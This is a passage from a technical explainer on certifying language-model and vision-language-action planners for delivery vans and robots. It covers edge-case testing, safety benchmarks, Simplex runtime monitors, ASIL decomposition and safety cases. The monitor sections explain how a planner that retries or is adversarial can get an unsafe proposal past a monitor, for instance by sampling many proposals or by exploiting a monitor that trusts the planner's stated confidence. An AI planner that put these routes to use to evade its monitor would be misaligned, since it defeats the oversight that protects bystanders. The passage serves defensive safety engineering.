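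Coverage is more convincing if people other than the planner's developers define the categories, for example by working with fire crews, and if the tests include pairs of scenes that look alike but require different actions. Even then, coverage measures how much of a list the developer has tested, not how safe the van is.

### Generating edge cases

Language models can help extend the list. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used two of them on a laptop to search for layouts that defeat a simulated robot. The robot had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in order without hitting obstacles. One model wrote each layout and the other criticised it, because a model that reviewed its own work tended to approve it. After each simulation, ordinary software checked the robot's score. If the robot had done badly, the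 first model wrote variations of that layout. Otherwise, it tried something new.

The researchers generated 512 layouts in this way and another 512 with each of two random methods. They ran every layout 50 times because the robot samples its actions. The robot completed fewer runs in the language model's layouts than in either random set, although its typical score was higher. The difference came from more extremely bad results. Such layouts are useful in a search for edge cases, where a few severe failures matter more than the average.

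One of the three worst layouts had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, and the robot hit obstacles 89 times in 50 runs. According to the generator's description, it had revised this layout to leave a clear corridor and reduce crashes. A developer should therefore rely on the simulation results and use the generated descriptions only to sort them.

Hodge and colleagues map the method onto ISO 21448 because each failure it finds turns an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one, with a layout that engineers can replay. But their robot has a small controller trained by trial and error, and their scenarios vary only the positions and sizes of objects and the order of tiles. The experiment does not show that a language model can find the scenes another language model misinterprets. A generator trained on similar data could miss the same hazards as the planner, and the small models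 in the study tended to repeat a few themes.

Finding failures through search also does not give the failure rate on the road. If the van fails in 100 of 512 scenarios chosen for difficulty, it will not necessarily fail in a fifth of street scenes. To estimate risk, the developer must work out how often each scenario occurs on the road, and there may be no data for a newly invented scenario.

### When a simulation is credible

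Most of these tests have to run in simulation, so their value depends on the simulator. ISO/PAS 34506, published in autumn 2026, is the first international standard for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, assessments under the standard examine how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. Manufacturers can use the results to support an application for approval under a new United Nations regulation on automated driving, but must still meet the regulation's requirements.

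Checking how testers use a simulator matters because a simulator that is good enough for one purpose may be useless for another. A simulator could reproduce the van's braking distance to the centimetre and still show firefighters as ordinary pedestrians who never wave. Its results would then be credible evidence about whether the van can stop in time, but not about whether the planner can identify when to stop. For a VLA, the images also matter. In *VLADriveBench*, simulated images probably made Alpamayo 1.5 rely more on its text, so its errors in a simulator may not match its errors on the road.

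A developer can test for this by recreating real drives in the simulator and comparing the planner's decisions scene by scene. Agreement in ordinary traffic would not be enough, because the developer needs the simulator most for scenes that are rare in real recordings. Betschinske and colleagues compared ten ways to reduce road testing, including simulated road trials, and found that none could fully replace it.

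### Completing a task safely

Every test needs a definition of failure. Robotics researchers commonly report only how often a robot completes its task. By that measure, a delivery van succeeds if it delivers its parcel on time, even if it drives over a hose on the way.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on two existing simulated benchmarks, one with tabletop tasks and one with kitchen tasks. It left the tasks unchanged and checked the robots' movements against eight kinds of safety rule. For instance, contact forces must not exceed 200 newtons, objects unrelated to the task must not move more than 5 millimetres, and the robot must not tilt an object more than 15 degrees while carrying it. Each rule applies only where it suits the task, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

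The table shows four of the 27 results. A run can be safe without being successful, for example if the robot hardly moves.

| Model and benchmark | Runs completed | Runs that broke no safety rule | Runs completed but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, tabletop | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% |
| OpenVLA-7B, tabletop | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, kitchen | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, kitchen | 43.1% | 52.0% | 20.0% |

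Fifteen tabletop models completed more than 90% of their runs but broke a rule in 18% to 28% of all runs. In the kitchen, between 38% and 56% of each model's successful runs were unsafe. Xiaomi's model completed almost twice as many kitchen runs as GigaWorld's without being any safer. Improving only the completion rate may therefore not make a model safer.

These percentages measure rule violations, not accidents. Moving a salt shaker by 6 millimetres breaks a rule but harms nobody. The scenes contained no people, and simulated contact forces can be inaccurate. Some rules may also conflict with the task. When robots moved an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every model broke a rule. Moderate changes to the limits left the ranking of the models largely intact but changed the absolute rates. In a small test with a physical arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

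Once developers can measure which successful runs are safe, they can train a model to prefer them. Fan and colleagues did this with π0.5, using pairs of successful runs in which only one was safe. On one set of tabletop tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%, while the completion rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

### Certifying by outcomes alone

If laboratory tests leave so much uncertain, there is a good case for regulators to approve a planner on its road record alone, regardless of how it works. Safety standards exist to prevent injuries, and a fleet's injury rate measures those directly. Traceability and code coverage are indirect evidence, and they work poorly for trained models. A rule about outcomes would apply equally to a conventional planner and a VLA, and regulators would not have to settle whether written reasoning is faithful. Authorities already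 judge human drivers by a short test and their later conduct.

Delaying certification until regulators understand the planner may also leave more people injured. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also cites a RAND study in which introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

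The main weakness of this approach is that rare, severe events affect the record only after somebody is hurt. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses without a collision, so the crash data would have given no reason to act, but NHTSA intervened because of the behaviour. Crash statistics can also omit harm altogether. Teoh and colleagues did not count running over small road debris as a crash, and a fire crew that loses its water, or an ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi, would not be recorded as a crash victim.

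The record may also stop applying when the world or the software changes. The Waymo safety update provides some evidence to the contrary, reporting that results held up as the company expanded, with 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. But a bad update may barely change a pooled average. If a new release had driven 5 million of Waymo's 271 million miles at twice the usual injury-crash rate, the overall rate would have risen by less than 2%. Regulators would need figures for each release, which would be less certain because the samples are smaller.

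They would also need mileage from every operator. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because no other company published suitable mileage and no national rule required companies to publish it. The comparison therefore left out Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

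Finally, the public bears the risk while a new planner builds a road record, and bystanders, such as a firefighter on the kerb, have not agreed to take part. If the planner's true failure rate equals the target, a test of 3.0 / λ₀ hours will produce three failures on average unless someone stops it early. Human drivers would also have caused some harm in those hours, so the fair measure is the difference between the planner's harm and theirs. Nobody knows that difference until the test is well under way.

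A regulator can limit that exposure by requiring other evidence before the first drive and letting the fleet grow in steps. Waymo describes a similar process, in which it decides before deployment whether a release is safe enough, then uses crash data to check that decision.

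## Independent monitors and fallback behaviour

Neither tests nor analysis can show in advance how often the van's planner will misjudge a scene, so many engineers prefer not to base the safety argument on the planner at all. They add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks each proposed action before the van carries it out. When the monitor rejects an action, a fallback such as a controlled stop takes over. If the monitor and fallback both work, the planner's mistakes cause delays rather than deaths.

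### The Simplex pattern

Engineers call this arrangement Simplex. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered it for control systems, according to Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper that Sha co-wrote. In the van it would work like this:

1. The uncertified planner proposes an action, such as a trajectory for the next few seconds.
2. A certified monitor predicts the result. It checks whether the action would break a safety limit and whether the fallback would still work afterwards.
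3. If the action passes both checks, the controller carries it out.
4. If not, a certified fallback takes over and brings the van to a safe state.

The monitor must also check that the fallback, braking to a stop, would still be safe after each action, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the van is travelling at 30 km/h, and its brakes take half a second to respond and then slow it at 4 m/s². It needs about 13 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore reject any action that would leave the van at that speed with less than 13 metres of clear road ahead, even if the action itself would not cause a collision.

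The monitor can be far simpler than the planner because it only has to recognise dangerous routes. A collision check uses distances, speeds and braking performance, and engineers can write it as a short program and verify it.

### Putting the integrity level on the monitor

ISO 26262 allows developers to assign different integrity levels to the planner and to its monitor and fallback. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that in ASIL decomposition, developers split a safety requirement into redundant requirements for separate elements, each of which must achieve the safety goal independently. An ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one that needs only ordinary quality management. The last split suits a language-model planner because the monitor and fallback carry the full ASIL D requirement and the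 planner needs no ASIL.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) suggests pairing an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function with a less demanding ASIL B monitor and a verified mechanism for reaching a safe state. But under the usual decompositions of ASIL D, the AI component would then also have to meet ASIL B, and even the ASIL B development rules fit a vision-language-action model (VLA) badly.

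All these splits require independence. Without enough of it, both requirements keep the original level, so the planner would have to meet ASIL D after all. Developers have to rule out two kinds of dependent failure:

- **Cascading failures**, in which a fault spreads from one element to the other. The planner might use so much processing time that the monitor responds too late. exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* quotes the standard's word for a failure that spreads to a higher-rated element, "interference". A chipmaker's engineering blog, Analog Devices' *Freedom from interference control of mixed ASIL criticalities*, notes that placing an unrated channel beside an ASIL channel calls for a detailed analysis of such failures.
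- **Common-cause failures**, in which one event disables both elements. In the van, the planner and the monitor might read the same object list. If the perception software left the hose off the list, neither could respond to it.

Decomposition suits the fire hose case less well than it suits a broken chip. According to ISO (2018), the part of ISO 26262 that contains these rules does not address how well a system performs when nothing has malfunctioned, and the van's problem is of that kind. *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems* (2019), the same SAE paper under its pre-publication title, proposes extending the analysis of dependent failures to SOTIF shortcomings. Even with that extension, the monitor must achieve the safety goal by itself, so if the goal includes not crossing a charged hose, the monitor must be able to prevent the crossing without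 the planner's help.

### Replacing the planner without a new safety argument

If a developer meets these demands and the safety argument depends only on the monitor and the fallback, the developer can retrain or replace the planner without repeating the argument. Random sampling, unfaithful written reasoning and an unknown failure rate would then affect how often the van stops, but not whether it is safe.

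Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved that this holds even for a hostile planner that knows everything about the scene, on four conditions:

- The planner has no way to reach the brakes and steering except through the monitor.
- The monitor does not relax its checks on the planner's word. If it waived a check whenever the planner reported high confidence, a bad planner could get anything admitted by always reporting it.
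- The developer has shown at design time that the van stays safe as long as it carries out only safe proposals or engages the fallback in time.
- The monitor certifies a whole set of safe actions instead of testing proposals one at a time.

Under these conditions, the chance of breaking a safety limit during a drive has an upper bound:

chance of a violation ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η

Γ is the chance that the monitor's estimate of the van's surroundings ever excludes the true state. Each ε is the chance that the monitor, at one decision, allows an action that would be unsafe in some state consistent with the estimate. η is the chance that the design-time argument fails, and none of these terms depends on the planner.

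The ε terms add up quickly. The van makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of one in a million per decision would add 3.6 percentage points to the bound. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic calculation for admission, which reduces every ε to zero and leaves all the statistical risk in the estimate. Every quantity in the estimate must also be right at the same time. If there are 13 quantities, each with its own 95% interval, and their errors are independent, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time.

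### When the planner can try again

Developers often break the last of the four conditions by having a learned planner sample several trajectories, or try again after a rejection, until one passes. If all *k* proposals are unsafe and the monitor wrongly admits each one independently with probability *a*, the chance that it admits at least one is 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ.

| Proposals tried | *a* = 5% | *a* = 1% | *a* = 0.1% |
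|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |

A monitor that blocks 95% of unsafe proposals when tested on one at a time will let at least one through in most scenes where the planner makes 50 unsafe proposals. This can happen without adversarial behaviour if the planner keeps retrying after each rejection.

The increase depends on how the monitor's errors are related across proposals. If the monitor makes the same error on every proposal, further tries do not raise the chance. In the worst case, the chance rises to *k* times *a*, up to a maximum of 1. Ten slightly different paths across the same fire hose would probably all pass or all fail, so repeated tries may matter less in that case than with a monitor that runs a noisy statistical test on each path.

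The solution is to work out the permitted actions before checking any proposal. The monitor uses its estimate to calculate which actions would be safe in every state it cannot rule out, and the van may carry out only those. The planner can then submit 5,000 proposals without raising the risk, because an unsafe action can get through only if the permitted set already contains it. Wan and colleagues proved that a low chance of this error is both necessary and sufficient to keep unsafe proposals out, regardless of the planner.

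### Scenes the monitor cannot tell apart

A further theorem in the same paper limits what any monitor can achieve with ambiguous data. Take two scenes and one action that is safe in the first scene and unsafe in the second. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the chance that the monitor certifies an unsafe action in the dangerous scene, and β is the chance that it refuses the action in the harmless one. δ measures how well the monitor's data separate the two scenes, from 0 if the data are statistically identical to 1 if they always differ. In words, a monitor that can hardly tell the scenes apart must either admit dangerous actions or refuse harmless ones.

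Suppose δ is 0.2 for a lidar-based monitor that has to distinguish a charged fire hose, which is dangerous to cross, from a cable cover of the same height. If the monitor allows crossing for 1% of hoses, it must refuse crossing for at least 79% of cable covers. If it refuses crossing for only 5% of cable covers, it will allow crossing for at least 75% of hoses. Observing for longer helps only if the sensors register some difference between the two.

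Wan and colleagues describe three ways to operate safely despite the ambiguity. The developer can exclude the dangerous scene at design time, for instance by closing a street to the fleet when the fire service reports a call-out. The van can take only actions that are safe in both scenes, such as steering round the object whatever it is, or it can hand over to the fallback.

### Why a geometric monitor admits the crossing

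Bansal and colleagues describe a monitor with a collision check that engineers can verify. It uses a classical lidar algorithm proven to detect any obstacle whose height is at least *k* times its distance plus a constant *b*. With the invented values *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 10 centimetres, the guarantee covers an obstacle 20 metres away only if it is at least 30 centimetres high. A charged hose is perhaps 7 centimetres high, so the guarantee would not cover it at any distance. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles are stationary and sensors are working, and it does not cover identifying what an obstacle is.

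Better detection would not have protected the hose, because a geometric monitor would compare the hose's diameter with the van's tyres and ground clearance, classify it as passable and allow the trajectory.

This would not contradict the theorem about replacing the planner, because Wan and colleagues let the developer define which actions are safe. If the definition permits driving over low objects, the guarantee holds even when the van bursts a hose. The developer also loses the freedom to replace the planner, since a new one that crosses ten times as many hoses would burst ten times as many without changing the bound.

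The developer can extend the definition to forbid crossing a hose in use. The monitor then has to determine whether the strip on the road is a hose, whether a crew is using it and whether ramps protect it. Camera images may contain this information, so δ could be close to 1, but software still has to interpret them. The developer did not trust the planner to make this judgement, and a monitor that can make it may be as hard to certify as the planner. Engineers have proposed several ways around this problem.

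### Rules about meaning

A monitor can apply semantic rules without interpreting the scene itself if something else supplies the labels. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that checks commands from robots' language-model planners, such as "go to the hall", against a map with labelled regions and rules such as "never enter the construction area".

Researchers found that a monitor can miss a violation because the command does not show the route. In 12 cases designed to test this, the monitor accepted every plan when it checked only the listed commands. After the researchers expanded each command into the regions along its route, the monitor rejected all 12 plans. It also gave the expected verdict in the 16 control cases. In an offline test with a real language-model planner, 5 of the 14 cases ended in interface errors without any safety verdict.

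The van's developer could likewise have the monitor check the full trajectory instead of a command like "proceed". But in every test the construction area was already labelled on the map, and Das and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on the map being correct. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, warn that perception errors carry over into such maps. They recommend that components report "unknown" when their data are unreliable or contradictory. In the van, an "unknown" report could trigger the rule to stop for anything not known to be safe to cross, but a planner or detector that confidently mislabels the hose as a cable cover would not send one.

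### Checks on the whole mission

A command can also be safe for the next few seconds but wrong for the journey as a whole. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested a monitor that predicts whether a command would make the vehicle skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted region or run out of fuel. They tested it by injecting such errors into the commands in a simple motorway simulation.

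With no monitor, the vehicle completed its mission in about 44% of 108 runs. A conventional Simplex monitor, which checked only for collisions and similar dangers, detected none of the mission errors and left the success rate unchanged. The mission-level monitor raised it to about 73%. In a smaller test with a learned planner, success rose from 28% to 75%.

The comparison is partly one-sided, because the conventional monitor had no information about the mission. Still, it shows that a monitor protects only against the kinds of error its designers built it to catch. A mission-level monitor would have kept the van off the street if somebody had marked the street as restricted, but it would not have detected the fire.

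### Learned inputs and a second model

Safety standards generally exclude unverified machine-learning outputs from the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is stricter than necessary. They prove that a monitor can keep its guarantee while using a learned output if that output neither feeds into the function being monitored nor comes from it. Their obstacle monitor may therefore use learned lane detection, but not a learned step that the main obstacle detector also relies on, because a fault in that step could cause errors in both.

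Giving the monitor lane information reduces needless braking. In one simulated test, the learned driving software missed an obstacle in the neighbouring lane. The original monitor treated the obstacle as a threat, and the car completed only one of ten runs. With lane information, it completed seven. The car hit nothing with either monitor. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both monitors always stopped the car in time, whereas the unmonitored car crashed in all ten runs.

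The proof covers only errors in obstacle detection. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that if lane detection fails at the same time, the car is at greater risk than with the original monitor. In their experiment, one end-to-end model performed both functions, so a single unusual image could plausibly cause both to fail.

For the hose, Wan and colleagues point to a safer way to use a learned component, which is to let it remove actions from the certified set but never add any. The van could keep its verified geometric monitor and add a learned detector of emergency scenes that can only veto. A faulty veto could stop the van needlessly but could not make the monitor approve a path into a wall. The van could still cross a hose that the detector missed, so the developer could not treat the veto as a guarantee.

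The detector could be a second language model. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes decomposition as relying on diversity as well as redundancy, so the second model should differ from the planner in its training data and design. Proving that it differs enough takes a lot of testing. If the planner mishandles 1% of hose scenes, the developer needs about 10,000 scenes to collect 100 of its errors. If the second model misses 10 of those 100, its true miss rate on the planner's errors could be from about 5% to 18%. Testing the second model on ordinary hose scenes would take less work but would not show whether the two models fail on the same scenes.

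The second model also needs the authority to block an action. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) fed facts stated by a vision-language model into two learned components of an existing driving planner. The facts changed the planner's choices but did not improve its driving.

If a developer has trained the planner against one monitor, Shinde and colleagues want a different, independent monitor to check the vehicle's actual driving. The safety case should then report how many problems the second monitor detects and how many false alarms it raises.

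### When stopping is dangerous

Every argument for a monitor depends on the fallback being safe. The obvious fallback for a delivery van is to stop. This is usually right, but a van that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train, and one that stops with a front wheel on a fire hose cuts off the water, just as it would if it kept going.

The monitor can prevent some of these cases by acting earlier. If it lets the van enter a level crossing only when there is room on the far side, the van never needs to stop on the rails. This works because level crossings are on the map. The map doesn't show where a stopped van would obstruct an emergency response, and those places can change within a minute.

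A car that stops as a fallback can still obstruct others, as a Waymo car did when it blocked a road after the gas explosion in Dallas. According to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), it held up emergency crews for more than three minutes, and a remote dispatcher added to the delay by asking for an officer's identification. The stationary car hurt nobody directly. But to choose a better place to stop, a fallback would have to interpret the emergency, which requires the kind of judgement that the Simplex pattern was meant to avoid.

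Slowing down isn't always a good compromise either, as Waymo's flood recall showed. Tsai and Hariri's results also suggest that detecting an error is often easier than recovering from it. The fallback in their simulation followed the lane and reduced speed. It engaged in all 30 of the failed runs they examined with their mission-level monitor. In 24 of those runs, the vehicle also violated a basic driving-safety limit. Traffic was dense in 21 of the 30. A developer who presents a monitor as safety evidence should therefore test the fallback from the situations in which the monitor will actually trigger it, not just from an empty road.

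### Force limits and protective stops for robots

Factory robots are where the Simplex idea works best. The machinery standard ISO 13849 grades each safety function from Performance Level a to e, with e the strictest, partly by how often it may fail dangerously. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, and ISO/TS 15066 describe how people can work near industrial robots. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, list four arrangements:

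- In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared area.
- In hand-guiding, a person leads the arm directly.
- In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as a person approaches.
- In power and force limiting, the robot cannot press or strike a person harder than a set limit.

These functions limit the harm from contact whatever the planner commands. If a VLA mistakes a colleague's arm for a box, the robot's force limit still caps how hard it can push. The monitor only has to measure force or distance, so it doesn't need to interpret the scene. Cutting the power usually leaves an ordinary robot arm in a safe state.

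However, the limits do not cover harm that depends on what an object is for. A robot can place a power bank on a hot cooktop, as the robots in HazardArena did in simulation, without exceeding any force or speed limit. The van has the same problem, because it is heavy enough to crush a hose at walking pace.

Cutting the power also does not put a humanoid robot in a safe state. If it loses power while walking, it falls over, possibly onto somebody. Ding and colleagues at Siemens use the term "fail-passive gap" for the mismatch between the assumption in the standards that a machine without power is harmless and a humanoid's need to keep its balance controller running to stay safe.

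Researchers measured the gap by building a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried small cubes in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain detected anyone entering, and a safety controller sent a wireless stop command. In a comparable Siemens design for ordinary machines, two heavy-duty switches cut the power. The whole Siemens chain has a calculated rate of about seven dangerous failures per billion hours and reaches Performance Level e. In the humanoid cell, the robot's balance software takes the place of the switches, and nobody has established its failure rate.

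The robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop. If it is on one leg when the stop command arrives, it generally has to put the other foot down first, and stopping abruptly can make it fall. Detection and transmission brought the worst case to about 1.1 seconds. The standard for placing safety devices uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so the light curtain must be at least 1.76 metres from the hazard, which is more than the length of the cell's shorter side. The robot may also walk towards the person, so the researchers had to restrict its route and speed.

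The robot came to a balanced standstill in all 12 tests in which its communications were cut. This is encouraging, but at the usual 95% confidence level the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. Researchers have also trained a monitor to predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely. Ding and colleagues think it could reduce the risk, but because it is learned from data, it does not provide the failure rate that certification needs.

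### Paired systems in production

Two major developers describe systems that resemble Simplex, although neither publishes enough detail for an outsider to check the independence of the parts.

Waymo says a separate safety layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws as a backstop. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said the company is cautious about relying on a single end-to-end system because even the best AI models still hallucinate.

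Waymo's safety layer is itself AI-based and draws on reinforcement learning, so it is not the small, fully verified program of the classic pattern. It also may not be independent. In Waymo's 2025 description, one decoder generates both the car's trajectories and the signals for validating them. If the safety layer relies on those signals, a decoder error could affect both the trajectories and the check. Bansal and colleagues' rule against shared upstream steps would forbid this dependence in a monitor with a formal guarantee.

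The same description includes a scene much like the fire hose, in which a vehicle is burning ahead but the lane beside it is physically clear. Waymo's vision-language model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. The judgement about what the fire means comes from the model that helps to plan, and if the model failed to provide it, a check against physical limits might well let the car drive past the fire. A check against traffic laws could flag the hose in places where the law protects it, if the software recognised it as a hose in use.

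In DRIVE AV, the driving software that NVIDIA supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end AI system does the core driving and a parallel classical system provides redundancy and guardrails. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani, the head of NVIDIA's automotive business, describes this redundancy as covering sensing, planning and execution.

On a product page, NVIDIA calls the classical system "safety-certified" without naming a standard, integrity level or assessor. It also places Alpamayo in the end-to-end system, presumably in distilled form.

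Kani lists certificates for DriveOS and for NVIDIA's cybersecurity process, but neither covers the driving software. The closest is TÜV Rheinland's assessment of DRIVE AV against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems. Kani does not report how often the classical system overrides the AI, or how often it fails to when it should. An assessor would need both figures, and would also need to know how the classical system responds to a fire hose.

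## Safety cases, AI standards and official approval

By this stage the van's developer has a hazard analysis, test results, certificates for some components and a description of the monitor. None of these shows by itself that the van is safe. A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### How a safety case differs from a checklist

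With a checklist, an assessor confirms that the developer did each listed thing. If one item is "test the planner in emergency scenes", a single test is enough to tick it. In a safety case, the developer must also explain why the results support the conclusion, and the assessor can challenge each step of the argument. For example, if the developer claims that the van crosses at most one in 10,000 of the fire hoses it meets, the argument must address whether the test scenes resemble real streets, whether the simulated hoses are realistic enough to test the planner, and whether the tested version is the one in the van.

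This freedom makes it easy to argue towards a conclusion that everybody already believes. A British Nimrod aircraft that exploded in 2006, killing 14 people, had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared it had already assumed the aircraft was safe. A good safety case therefore records the strongest objections to each claim as well as the evidence for it.

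### A safety case for the van

The top claim might be, "Version 1.0 of the van, driving on approved residential streets in daylight with nobody on board, poses no unreasonable risk to people." This claim specifies a version and an operational design domain (ODD), and the acceptance criterion defines "unreasonable". The developer then divides the claim into sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Strongest objection |
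|---|---|---|
| 1. After a hardware or software fault, the van reaches a safe state | ISO 26262 documents, component certificates, injected faults | A stopped van may block a fire crew |
| 2. The van leaves its ODD in time | Tests at the boundary and beyond it | Some emergency scenes have no fire engine or firefighter in view |
| 3. The planner handles the hazardous situations on the developer's list | About 30,000 hose scenes in simulation, some on a track | Simulated hoses may mislead the planner less than real ones |
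| **4. The planner seldom misjudges situations that nobody listed (hardest to support)** | Fleet driving, searches for edge cases | Nobody knows what these situations are or how often they occur |
| 5. The monitor blocks dangerous trajectories | Proofs, tests of the monitor and fallback | Its definition of "dangerous" may omit hoses |
| 6. The developer finds failures after release and renews the evidence | Incident reports, update procedure | A van that crosses a hose without bursting it may leave no report |

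The most direct evidence for sub-claim 4 is a long record of driving with nobody on board, which does not exist when the developer applies for approval. The developer can make the safety case depend less on this claim by restricting the ODD, making the van stop for anything it has not identified as safe to cross, or basing more of the argument on the monitor. But the case will still depend partly on the claim as long as the van needs ordinary knowledge to do its job.

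### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), was the first of the AI-specific documents considered here. It is a technical report, which contains advice and examples but no requirements, so a developer cannot claim to conform to it. It starts from the observation that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some forbid it. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report gives an example of how to classify AI on two scales, the first of which is how the system uses the AI.

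| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A VLA that drives the van without an independent monitor |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions | A model that diagnoses a dirty camera |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | The teacher model from which the developer distils the planner |
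| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A model that helps engineers write the camera diagnosis |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The same VLA behind a certified monitor |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A chatbot that tells customers when their parcel will arrive |

The report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. A planner checked by a monitor does this, since a worse planner makes more proposals that the monitor must reject. A developer who can show that the monitor works with any planner might argue for level D, which requires "sufficient segregation and behaviour control".

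The second scale is the technology class. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards. In Class II, the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, engineers cannot identify such methods. Parts of one component can fall into different classes. The report puts the C++ libraries beneath a neural network in Class I, and deep learning models more probably in Class II or III.

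The class depends on the task as well as the model. A language model that picks one of five commands for a robot in a closed yard could plausibly be Class II, because the developer can list the situations the robot will meet and test them. The van's planner has some tasks like this, such as keeping its distance from parked cars. But the planner as a whole is in Class III, because its developer also relies on it to judge what unlisted objects mean, and no known method limits how often it gets that wrong.

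Testing, redundancy and supervision by conventional software, all of which the report discusses, help with known hazards, and a developer could argue that they are the additional methods Class II requires. For sub-claim 4, however, testers need to know how often each kind of scene occurs, and the designers of a supervising program need a definition of what it must prevent.

For Class III at levels A1 to C, the report gives no set of properties and methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently, because none was known in January 2024. At level D, existing risk-reduction concepts apply to every class. Developers therefore have a strong reason to isolate a language-model planner from the safety function, though the classification does not prohibit other designs.

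### ISO/PAS 8800 and data nobody specified

The counterpart for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI part of a vehicle. ISO considered detailed requirements impossible because the applications vary so much and the technology changes so fast.

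It includes a causal model that traces functional insufficiencies to their sources. Developers use this model to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. For the van, the wrong output is a trajectory across the hose. The developer can investigate three possible causes, among others: too few hose scenes in the driving data, a training reward that favours maintaining speed, and a fault in compressing the AI model for the van's computer.

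The cause might also lie in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from text and images collected mostly from the internet. If that data included thousands of pictures of cars on driveways with garden hoses under their wheels, and very few of charged fire hoses, the base model could have learned that cars may cross hoses. A carmaker that bought or downloaded the model did not choose the data and often cannot inspect it, so the carmaker could suspect this cause but not confirm it.

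ISO's method for deriving requirements is similarly limited because it addresses supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer. The developer defines the range of inputs, restricts how often certain wrong outputs may occur, and sets measurable thresholds. For a neural network that processes camera images, a requirement might be "miss at most one in 10,000 pedestrians within 50 metres".

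In pretraining, a language-model planner mostly learns to predict the next piece of text, without labels showing which continuations would be safe. The developer may then fine-tune it on recorded drives, which is supervised learning, and adjust it further with rewards. ISO's method best fits the fine-tuning on recorded drives, but the "right answer" there is whatever the recorded driver did, which may not be the only safe choice.

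The dataset life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 runs from safety analysis through requirements, design, implementation, verification and validation to maintenance. The van's developer can follow it for the fine-tuning data, for example by requiring scenes of hoses with and without ramps, checking the labels, and adding new scenes after an incident. The developer can't follow most of these steps for the pretraining data, because another company assembled it before anyone had designed the van. The developer can only test the finished model, and even those results may be misleading. If the base model was trained on public driving videos, they may have included the test scenes.

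An assessor can disregard pretraining and judge the final model by its behaviour wherever the developer can test that behaviour thoroughly. One argument for disregarding pretraining altogether is that the base model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are only a starting point, and engineers have always started training from random numbers that nobody specified. However, the developer chose a pretrained model for its knowledge of situations that the driving data omit. Few tests cover those situations, and the pretraining data would be the best evidence of what the model had a chance to learn.

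Distillation creates another gap because the document covers the trained student model in the vehicle but not the development of the teacher that shaped much of its behaviour. ISO's stated scope excludes the development of AI elements outside the vehicle, and the document has no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. ISO suggests using the document as a reference for outside elements that have no guidance of their own, so a developer could apply it to the teacher voluntarily.

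### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

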